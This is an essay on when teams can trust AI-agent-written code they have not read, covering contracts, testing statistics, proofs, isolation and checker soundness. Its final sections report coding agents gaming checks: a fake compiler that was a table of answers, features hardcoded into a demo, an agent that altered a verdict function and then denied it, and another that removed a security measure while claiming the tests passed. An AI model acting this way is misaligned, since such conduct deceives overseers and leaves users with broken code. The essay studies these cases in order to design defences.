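| Average search time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Marked faults that weren't faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The people who had read only the description were much like someone who knows a module's interface page and opens its code for the first time. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Oertel and colleagues estimate that these people needed 87 seconds per fault, compared with 42 for code written with the model and 33 for code written alone. The raw search times are not exactly comparable because the ready-made code contained five faults and the rest four.

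These figures probably understate the difficulty in a real system, because each task involved a single function and the participants knew there were faults to find. Someone trying to find out why Train performs badly has to search 5,000 lines without knowing whether the fault is there. But the model saved the participants about ten minutes of writing per task and added only half a minute of searching. If a module rarely fails, leaving its code unread may still save time overall.

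People may not notice that they understand less. Of the 33 participants whose ratings Oertel and colleagues could use, 18 rated their understanding of the two programs equally. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of GitHub's Copilot assistant in existing codebases, found that completing a task did not reliably mean that someone understood the code.

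Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people could build on what an AI had written for them. They asked 54 computer science students to program a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The agent users produced better programs but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better than the chatbot users, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the programs each group started with.

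Some of the questions were about which functions the code contained, which a person who relies on interfaces doesn't need to know. But the agent users also did worse on questions about what a piece of code was for, which an interface page should explain. They had no such pages, so the experiment shows how well people understand code when they have neither written it nor received a good description of it.

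Student diaries in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) suggest where an interface description would help most. One student wrote that it was hard to fit generated code into a project without understanding it. An interface description can supply the knowledge needed for that, such as which types of data the code accepts. It would not have helped another student, who had trouble when the code needed changing and found that they couldn't follow even its simplest syntax.

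The difficulty seems to come more from being new to the code than from AI having helped write it. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, people without AI help extended programs that others had written with or without AI assistants. The trial found no clear evidence that either kind of program was faster to extend. However, it tested assistants that worked alongside a programmer, not agents that write whole systems.

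*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people made about 83% of the later changes to files that agents had written. These files changed less often than human-written ones, possibly because they were stable, but the study couldn't rule out that they were little used or hard for people to understand.

A person no longer has to read a module's code unaided, because an agent can read it and explain it. LaToza compares this with documentation, which covers only the questions its writers expected. A tool that reads the code can try to answer any question, but no developer has vouched for the answer, so the safest explanations are the ones a person can test. If an agent attributes Train's poor results to the 20-word limit, the team can remove the limit and see whether the score recovers.

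### Naur's objection

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that documents can never convey a full understanding of a program. In his view, the main result of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and the program text is secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the activities it supports, justify each part of it, and see how best to fit in a change. Naur thought that seeing how to fit in a change depends on recognising similarities between new demands and old ones, and that nobody can reduce this recognition to rules.

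His main example is a compiler. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation and written discussions of the design, and could ask group A for advice. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. The compiler already had features that made these patches unnecessary, and the documentation discussed them at length. Members of group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the later programmers' additions had made it useless.

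Naur concluded that a program "dies" when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if people keep using it. He wrote that recovering the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". If this is right, interface pages can't prepare anyone to change a system safely, and a system written by agents in sessions that have since ended may never have had a living theory.

The best reply accepts that a program's theory is held by the people who built it, and adds that people can build the structure without writing any of the code. A team that decided what Data, Train, Evaluate and Report should each hide knows the design from making those decisions, not from reading documents. At the level of modules, it can do everything Naur asks: say what each module is for, give the reasons for the boundaries, and judge where a new request belongs. Group A's advantage over group B came largely from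 this kind of knowledge, since group A knew what the existing structure already offered.

The team lacks a theory of the code inside the modules, but it could apply Naur's advice for dead programs. He recommended that a new team discard the program's text and solve the problem afresh, because fitting a theory to someone else's code is slow and frustrating. This was a drastic remedy for a whole program, but an agent might do it in an hour for one module with a good contract.

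*Maintainability in the age of coding agents* gives a reason not to replace code casually: the old code may contain weeks of corrections by people and has held up in real use, while the new code is still untested there. The reply to Naur therefore depends on a contract that records what the team learned from those corrections. The reply also applies only to the people who chose the boundaries. A colleague who joins later has only the pages to read, and Naur would have that person work alongside people who know the design.

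### Making behaviour readable from the structure

Naur thought it took a programmer to explain which part of a program corresponds to which activity in the world. Meng and Jackson (2025), in *What You See Is What It Does*, try to make this correspondence visible in the code's structure. They build a program from "concepts", independent services that each have a purpose users would recognise, such as commenting or upvoting. A concept may never call another or read its data. Separate rules called synchronizations define all connections between concepts.

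Jackson's slides use a restaurant-booking program as an example. The concept Availability keeps track of free tables, and Reserving keeps track of who has booked what. In an ordinary program, the function that makes a reservation might ask Availability for a free slot and then mark it as taken, so a reader would have to open the function to discover the connection. Here a synchronization contains it:

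- When a user requests a table at a restaurant for a certain time,
- where Availability has a free slot at that restaurant and time,
- then Reserving records the reservation, and Availability marks the slot as taken.

If the restaurant also wants to send confirmations, the programmer can add another rule without changing either concept. An interface page shows what each module offers, but these rules also show how the program uses it.

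Meng and Jackson describe how this helped them repair a fault. If a new user registered with an unacceptable password, the program rejected it, but a second attempt with a good password failed because the username was already taken. The system records which synchronization rule caused each action, so they could find the few rules involved and give them to a language model. The model traced the fault to the program creating the user before checking the password. Adding two rules and changing one solved the problem, and nobody had to read a concept's code. The method suited this fault because the fault was in the connections between concepts. If the password concept had compared passwords wrongly, someone would have had to read its code.

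The paper's only evaluation is a case study of the server side of a blogging site, based on a public benchmark called RealWorld. Meng and Jackson first wrote it by hand to show that the approach worked. Then a language model generated a second version. The model wrote almost all the concepts correctly on the first attempt, but the synchronizations took several rounds. The benchmark's tests did not check that only a comment's author could delete it, and the researchers found the missing rule through their own tests.

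The model made most of its mistakes in the rules that connect concepts. Jackson attributes this to familiarity, because many programs need a password concept, while the connecting rules are specific to one application. This pattern suits a division of labour in which people read the connecting rules and leave the rest to AI.

It is still an open question whether people find such programs easier to understand. Meng and Jackson looked at a few conventional versions of the same site and found that the code in these versions often broke its own layering, but they had not made a systematic comparison. Jackson has since taught the method to a class of 75 students, though his slides contain no measured results. Meng and Jackson also acknowledge that because each rule is so small, it is harder to see at a glance everything that follows from one action. For example, someone who reads only the booking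 rule wouldn't know about the confirmation.

### Boundaries that nobody chose

An agent often chooses the boundaries, although the reply to Naur assumed that people do. In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) use the term "vibe architecting" for architecture that results from the wording of prompts and not from deliberate design. They describe five ways this happens. Different models tend to structure code differently. An agent that splits a job among several sub-agents may also decide where the module boundaries go. Without explicit rules, agents use defaults learned in training. Project templates come with a framework and a database already chosen. The protocol that a coding tool uses to connect to other services can also determine how the finished program connects to them.

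All of this takes seconds, and the agent usually leaves no record of its reasons. To illustrate the effect, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts:

| What the prompt asked for | Lines of code | Files | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a list of common questions | 141 | 2 | None |
| Answers in a fixed data format | 472 | 4 | Format checks, retries and a fallback answer |
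| An agent that can search, look up accounts and call a person | 827 | 6 | A list of tools, a loop to run them and a database |

Konrad and colleagues regard the three programs as structurally different solutions to the same task. But much of the extra code was to be expected because the prompts asked for different features, and the paper presents the comparison as an illustration, not proof. The sixty-change experiment in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* is better evidence because every condition had the same change requests. In that experiment, prompt wording mattered much less when the architecture already determined where new code should go, so a team can reduce vibe architecting by deciding the main boundaries before an agent starts.

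If an agent doesn't record why it divided a system as it did, people can still learn what its modules are supposed to do and use them correctly, but they won't know why the boundaries are there. Suppose an agent divides Evaluate into two modules, Predict and Score, because it wanted two sub-agents to work at the same time. A team member who later reads the documentation might reasonably assume that someone expected the scoring method to change often, and might go to some trouble to preserve the division. Parnas saw maintenance programmers undo good decisions because nobody had explained them. As this example shows, a missing explanation could also lead people to keep an arbitrary decision.

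Konrad and colleagues recommend recording each decision and having the tool show the consequences of a prompt before it writes any code. For example, it could warn that a fixed data format will add about 330 lines and two new ways to fail. Asking the agent for its reasons afterwards is less reliable. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that the answer may be a plausible invention, and would rather get no explanation than a made-up one.

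The team can instead examine the boundary the way Parnas compared his two index programs. It lists the changes it expects, such as a new scoring method or a different type of model, and counts how many modules each change would affect if Predict and Score were separate and if both were inside Evaluate. If separating them confines any of these changes to fewer modules, the team has a reason to keep the boundary, whatever the agent's reason was. Otherwise, the team can merge them and have one less page to read.

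## When the boundary is enough for trust

A team member can understand every interface page of the e-mail pipeline and still be wrong to rely on the code behind it. They also need good reason to believe that each module does what its page says and that this is enough. The argument for trusting code that nobody has read has five premises:

1. The contract covers everything the team cares about.
2. The module satisfies its contract on every input.
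3. The module affects the rest of the system only through its interface.
4. The modules' contracts together imply the property the team wants from the whole system.
5. The tools that check all this are sound, meaning that they never accept something false.

If all five premises are true, the system has the property, no matter who wrote the code. In practice, each premise is only partly true, and making it truer requires some effort or trade-off.

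### What the contract leaves out

Data could guarantee that e-mails with identical text always go in the same group, but this wouldn't cover reworded copies. Suppose a customer writes "My parcel still hasn't come" and later "I'm still waiting for my parcel". If one e-mail is in the training group and the other is in the held-out group, the guarantee holds, but the model has been trained on something very close to a test item.

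In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose data is public. They searched all the data from its later training stages and a 1% sample of the earlier text. They found at least one training item that posed essentially the same task in different words for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming benchmark, and for every problem in MBPP, a simpler benchmark. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of these copies.

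When the researchers trained models on data with AI-written copies at roughly the natural rate, about 4 items in 10,000, scores on a set of reasoning problems rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Scores rose even on problems that had no copy in the training data, but in related experiments the gain mostly didn't extend to similar benchmarks. The effect varied between benchmarks, so subtracting ten points from a suspicious score won't reliably correct it.

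The e-mail team can strengthen the contract by keeping all of a customer's e-mails in one group. This would fix the parcel case, but not the case of two customers who copy the same complaint from a website. It would be better to check the aim without relying on the contract, by scoring the model on e-mails that arrived after training ended. If the score falls from 90% to 80%, the contract may have left something out, or the newer e-mails may just be harder. The team would have to look at the mistakes to find out.

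Proofs have the same weakness. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote security software and proved 49,280 statements about it. In one case the proof was correct, but nobody had specified the property that mattered. In another project, agents built a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes having Claude attack it with 105 million generated inputs. Claude found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it could crash the part that opens archives, which had no contract or proof.

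### What passing tests can establish

Suppose Data passes 10,000 tests on randomly chosen inputs. If it fails on a share *p* of such inputs, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 tests it gives 0.03%, so the team can be 95% confident that Data fails on fewer than about 3 inputs in 10,000. This may be good enough for a chart, but among a million inputs it would still allow up to 300 failures. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the team would need three million tests without a failure.

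The calculation assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the module will receive in use. It also applies to only one version of the code, so if an agent rewrites Data, the team has to run the tests again.

Random tests give almost no evidence about one particular input that somebody chooses. Suppose Train mislabels any e-mail that contains a certain ten-letter string. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so 10,000 tests with one random string each have roughly a one in 14 billion chance of including that string. The 0.03% limit is still correct, but a person who knows the string can cause the failure every time. Fuzzing tools find such faults more often because they choose inputs that reach new parts of the code. Those inputs aren't a random sample, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them.

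A proof covers chosen inputs as well as random ones. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, showed how someone can safely run a program from an author they don't trust:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions that must be true before and after the program runs.
2. The author writes the program and derives from it a logical statement. If the statement is true, the program obeys the policy.
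3. The author proves the statement and sends the proof with the program.
4. The receiver derives the statement again from the program it received and checks that the proof is a proof of that statement.
5. If the check succeeds, the receiver can run the program as often as it likes without further checks.

The program's author has to find the proof, which may be hard, but the receiver can check it quickly. If someone alters the program or the proof on the way, the check usually fails. If it still succeeds, the program still obeys the policy. The receiver has to trust its own policy, the tool that derives the statement to be proved, and the proof checker, which in its simplest form takes only a couple of pages of code.

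Necula tried this on small programs, including filters that select network packets inside an operating system. These filters ran ten times faster than filters written in a restricted language, which the operating system has to interpret and check as they run. But Necula doubted the method would work for programs of realistic size, because the proofs were hard to produce.

Coding agents have since made proofs much easier to produce, as the proofs for 123 open-source libraries show. An agent could deliver each new version of Data with a proof that the two groups share no record, and the team's system could refuse any version without one. The team would then have good reason to believe this premise for Data without reading its code.

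### Effects that bypass the interface

A module can return the right results and still affect the rest of the system in ways its contract doesn't mention. The Spectre vulnerability is an extreme case. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. *SoK* (2021), a survey of defences, explains that the data the processor loaded can still stay in the cache, a small, fast memory. Another program can then time its own memory accesses to infer data it has no permission to read.

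*Spectre Attacks* (2018) describes a test in which one program read the entire memory of another by exploiting the processor's timing. It also shows that JavaScript on a web page could get around a browser's protections. The program that leaks the data may still satisfy its contract, because few contracts cover what someone could learn from timing.

In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that two versions of XZ Utils, a data compression library, contained malicious code that might allow unauthorised access to computers (*Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094*). Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used the library, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Nothing in a compression library's interface indicates that the library could affect who can log in. Much of the attack was in test files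 and build scripts, so a person who read only the library's normal source code would probably have missed it.

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, emphasise that the attackers exploited the whole development process, including the community, to gain a legitimate position in the project. Reviewing who wrote the code would therefore have been weak protection. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* recommends having several people review each module, recording who approved it in a public log, and running it in a closed environment before certifying it.

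The main remedy is isolation, which means running a module where it can reach only what it needs. A library normally has all the permissions of the program that loads it. If Report runs separately, with permission to read the scores and no internet connection, a charting library inside it can't read the customers' e-mails or send them anywhere, so the team doesn't need to know whether the library is malicious.

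Isolation can go further by letting a module propose actions but not carry them out. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) applies this to device drivers, the programs that control hardware. Suppose the operating system asks to save data in disk blocks 100 to 107, and an AI-written driver tries to save it from block 200 onwards. Ordinary protection may not stop this, since the driver is allowed to use both places. In the proposed design, a small handwritten program called a mediator keeps the original request, compares it with the driver's proposal and rejects the proposal. Only the mediator can write to the disk, so the team can replace the driver without trusting the new one.

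Hu and colleagues have not built the system, and they acknowledge its limits. It doesn't prevent leaks through timing, a faulty specification would make the mediator approve the wrong actions, and a driver could do nothing. The mediator must also be able to recognise what an action means. A command to write certain data for a certain request is easy to compare with that request, but a change to a few bytes of a disk's directory could be part of creating a folder, renaming one or damaging it.

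In the e-mail pipeline, isolation would stop Evaluate from opening Data's files, but not from returning a false score, because it is allowed to return scores. Isolation also has to cover the tools that build and install a module, since they often run with wide permissions before these restrictions apply.

### Correct parts and a faulty whole

Suppose Train and Evaluate run at the same time, and each needs exclusive use of the team's only graphics processor and the folder that holds the model. Train reserves the processor first and then the folder. Evaluate reserves the folder first, so that the model can't change while it loads, and then the processor. If Train gets the processor and Evaluate gets the folder, neither will ever finish, because each is waiting for what the other holds.

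This is called a deadlock. Both modules may satisfy their contracts, because a postcondition only describes what is true if the code finishes. To prevent the deadlock, the whole system needs a rule that every module must reserve the processor before the folder. Any module that holds the folder then already has the processor and never has to wait for it. Either order would work, but someone has to choose one. Nobody would find the problem by studying Train or Evaluate alone.

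Modules can also overload one another. Suppose the four modules run as services, and each tries a request up to three times before giving up. When Data is too busy to answer, Train calls it three times and then fails, so Evaluate calls Train again, and Report in turn calls Evaluate again. One person opening the report can therefore cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to Data. If 100 people open it, a service that couldn't handle 100 requests receives up to 2,700. Trying three times is sensible for any one module, but if only Report repeats failed requests, the maximum falls to 300. A contract can make this multiplication visible by limiting how many calls a module may make for each call it receives.

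In both cases the team has to state the property it wants the whole system to have and check it directly. It can derive the property from the contracts, search the possible states with a model checker, or run tests on the complete pipeline.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that tests of the whole program matter particularly for agents' code. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. An agent gets a description of the task and tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then check the features in combination, which the description already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check selecting, joining and grouping records one at a time, while a hidden test does all three in one query.

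Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method the researchers used. Among tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, the largest gap in any run was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Size is only a rough guide, since some small tasks also had gaps. More capable models had smaller gaps.

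### Trusting the tools

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described a fault that reading source code could not reveal. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had changed a compiler so that it recognised the login program and secretly added a second password. On its own, this change would soon be noticed by anyone who read the compiler's source code.

So Thompson added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Someone could then delete both changes from the source code, and the compiler people ran would still contain them and pass them on to every later version. The source code of both the compiler and the login program would look clean. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and added that the same attack could be hidden lower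 down, in the hardware's instructions.

This problem affects everyone, including teams that read all their code. The usual remedy is to compare tools that are unlikely to share the same fault. David A. Wheeler later worked out how to do this for compilers. His method compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with anything and the process is deterministic, the final program should match the suspect compiler exactly. The method fails if both compilers carry the same hidden change, but an attacker would have had to tamper with both.

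Proof checkers are much smaller than compilers, but they also have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The disproof was invalid and passed only because of a fault in Lean, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released a fix within an hour of the report. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this fault, but according to Lean's July release notes (2026), it had a different one, and Kumar showed how a single false proof could exploit both.

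OpenAI's models then helped find three more ways to prove something false, described in the September notes from Lean (2026). Nanoda accepted one of those false proofs too. All three needed specially constructed input, so they are unlikely to affect a proof written in good faith. They matter if whoever writes the proof is trying to get it accepted by any means. The verified zlib had a related problem. The attack on it also exposed a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs, and every proof about a Lean program assumes that this software is correct.

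*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) is the fullest attempt to deal with these problems. Agents wrote every line of code and proof, and a person reviewed only the specifications. Many verification tools rely on solvers, programs that search for a counterexample. When a solver reports that none exists, a person has nothing to inspect, so Philipp's system accepts the answer only with a certificate that a verified checker can confirm. For most kinds of certificate, separate agents wrote two checkers with different tools. The work revealed faults in five solvers and three existing proof checkers.

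Each result also comes with a list of what people still have to trust: a proof checker, several compilers, the programs that read the input files, and the specifications. The list is long, but a team can examine it more easily than a general confidence in "verified" software. The specifications needed the most care. One failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' own validation reported complete success every time.

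### Honest mistakes and code written to pass its checks

The value of a passed test depends on how the code came to pass it. If an agent makes an honest mistake in Data, the mistake is unrelated to the tests, and random tests have a fair chance of finding it. If the agent changed the code until the tests passed, the tests are the cases in which the code is most likely to work. The rule of three then no longer bounds the failure rate, however many tests there are.

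SpecBench includes both kinds of failure. In many programs, features worked separately but didn't share information correctly, which could easily be an honest mistake. One agent, however, wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of answers to the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between results on visible and hidden tests "reward hacking", but one can't tell from the difference alone how much of it was deliberate, or even how much came from working towards the tests.

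In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library that other programs could use. The 222 tests ran on a small demonstration program, because users can't click on a library by itself. Without access to the tests, agents built real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. With access, agents passed 221 or 222 in eleven of twelve runs.

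But in seven of those runs, some or all of the tested features worked only because the agent had written them directly into the demonstration program, while the library's own versions were unused or missing. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library and reported that the work was complete. Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, since the tests were fair and the agents couldn't read them. The agents did what the tests measured and neglected the rest of the request. With only 18 runs and two models, the study shows that this happens but not how often.

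The researchers confirmed their findings by disabling parts of the library. In one case they emptied the code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a library that was really in use made 12 of them fail. The e-mail team could run a similar check by replacing the trained model with one that picks a topic at random. With three equally common topics, the score should fall to about 33%. If it stays at 90%, the score doesn't come from the model.

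Other remedies keep the agent away from the checks on its work. The team can hold back some tests and have a different agent run them on a clean copy. Philipp's system doesn't count anything an agent reports about its own work. That precaution seems justified, because an agent that had been told to attack the system changed the function that prints the final verdict, then reported that it had created nothing.

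Agents can also write the checks if they work from the request, not the code. *SpecGuard* (2026) has an agent write a formal specification without seeing the tests. If no program could satisfy both the specification and the tests, a proof checker confirms the conflict, and people can correct the task before a coding agent has a reason to work around it. The paper gives the example of an agent that removed a security measure the task had asked for and reported that all tests passed.

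Such checks are still unreliable on their own. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four agents wrote checks from descriptions of 291 tasks. Depending on the agent, the checks missed a real violation in 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected a correct program in 15% to 27%. They avoided both errors in only 45% to 63%. Using checks from several agents would help if the agents made different mistakes. The team would have to test this with programs it knows to be faulty.

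Teams often can't tell why an agent's code is wrong, and Philipp says that the project's results can't separate honest errors from gaming. A team can choose its checks without settling this. If the code could do little harm, the team can assume mistakes are honest and rely on ordinary tests. If the code could do more harm, the team should use checks that would still work if the author were trying only to pass them.

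### When the module is itself a trained model

The model that Train produces is also a module, since Evaluate uses it without depending on how it works inside. Reading its internals wouldn't help much, because they are numbers that training has adjusted. The model is harder to trust than any other part of the pipeline, mainly because nobody can write its full contract.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) explains that machine learning is useful precisely where people can't express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic. If the team could state exactly which e-mails are about Billing, it could program that rule without a model. The team can require the model to return one of three topics and easily check that it does, but the correct topic is defined only by the judgement of the people who labelled the examples.

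They also describe a problem called entanglement, which they summarise as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a simple model adds 2 points for the word "invoice" and 3 for "charged", and labels an e-mail Billing if it scores at least 3. An agent then changes Data to remove "charged" from every e-mail. The two words often appeared together, so when Train refits the model, the weight of "invoice" rises to 4 to compensate for the missing word. An e-mail that contains only "invoice" used to score 2 and now scores 4, so the model labels it Billing, even though Data hasn't changed that e-mail and nobody has edited Train's code.

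In ordinary code, information hiding would confine such a change to one module. A trained model combines all its inputs, so changing one can alter how it uses all the others. The same can happen when the team changes the training settings or the choice of examples. A contract specifying how the model treats "invoice" would be out of date after every training run.

A new model can meet a contract's required average score while doing worse on one kind of e-mail. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 held-out e-mails are about returns. The old model labels 1,800 e-mails correctly, including 170 about returns. The new one labels 1,840 correctly, including only 140 about returns. The overall score rises from 90% to 92%, which satisfies a contract that requires 90%, but the score for returns falls from 85% to 70%.

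Sculley and co-authors suggested keeping models separate where possible and watching for changes in their predictions. Later researchers have proposed several kinds of partial contract. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) recommends publishing a model's intended uses and its results for different groups, which would reveal the drop for returns. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) tests specific behaviour, such as whether the answer stays the same when a person's name is replaced. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved exact properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Such proofs work for conditions that can be written in numbers, such as distance and speed, but nobody has a formula that defines when an e-mail is about a return.

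None of these is a full contract, so the team also has to limit what the model can do. The model can propose a topic while ordinary code decides what happens next. That code can reject an answer that isn't one of the three topics, send uncertain cases to a person, and refuse to pay a refund based on the label alone. The team can then write a contract for the model and code together, such as "no refund without a person's approval", and prove it without knowing anything about the model.

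### How much checking is enough

Reading the code is not a perfect standard to compare with. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people missed about one fault in nine in short functions that they had written themselves, and reading would not have exposed Thompson's compiler. The practical question is whether the checks are strong enough for what the code can do and for how easily people can undo it:

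| What the unread code does | If it goes wrong | Checks that would justify not reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Arranges the charts in Report | Someone notices, and an agent repairs it | Ordinary tests |
| Calculates the score that decides which model the company uses | A worse model may run for months, but the company can replace it | Assertions in every run, tests the agent never saw, and a score on new e-mails |
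| Sends each e-mail to a department | Some customers wait longer, and staff forward their e-mails | The same checks, with a gradual start and regular samples that people inspect |
| Deletes old e-mails | The e-mails are gone | Isolation, and a small program that people have read and that alone can delete |
| Protects customers' passwords | Attackers can look for the one input that fails, and nobody can take back stolen data | Proofs of the security properties, isolation, and independent checkers |

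These levels of checking are a judgement, since no study has measured how much each kind of use needs, but they follow from the premises. Random tests are reasonable evidence when inputs arrive by chance and a few failures do little harm, but poor evidence when someone can choose the input or when even one failure is unacceptable.

It is often easier to make a mistake reversible than to prove that it can't happen. If the company keeps deleted e-mails for another 30 days, weaker checks on the agent may be enough, provided someone notices a mistaken deletion in that time. An inflated score is easy to correct once someone notices it, but it can do harm for years because the chart looks normal. So the case in the second row of the table needs stronger checks than its modest stakes might suggest.

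Checks at the boundary aren't enough if the team can't state what the code must do, can't undo its effects, and can't build a mediator that would recognise a wrong action. In that case, people who understand the code's purpose have to read it, or the team should not use it for the task.

The level also depends on the use, not the code, so it is easy to get wrong later. Suppose the company starts to pay a bonus based on the score in Report. Evaluate's code is unchanged and all its tests still pass, but people now have a reason to look for e-mails that raise the score, so the checks that were enough for an internal chart are no longer enough.
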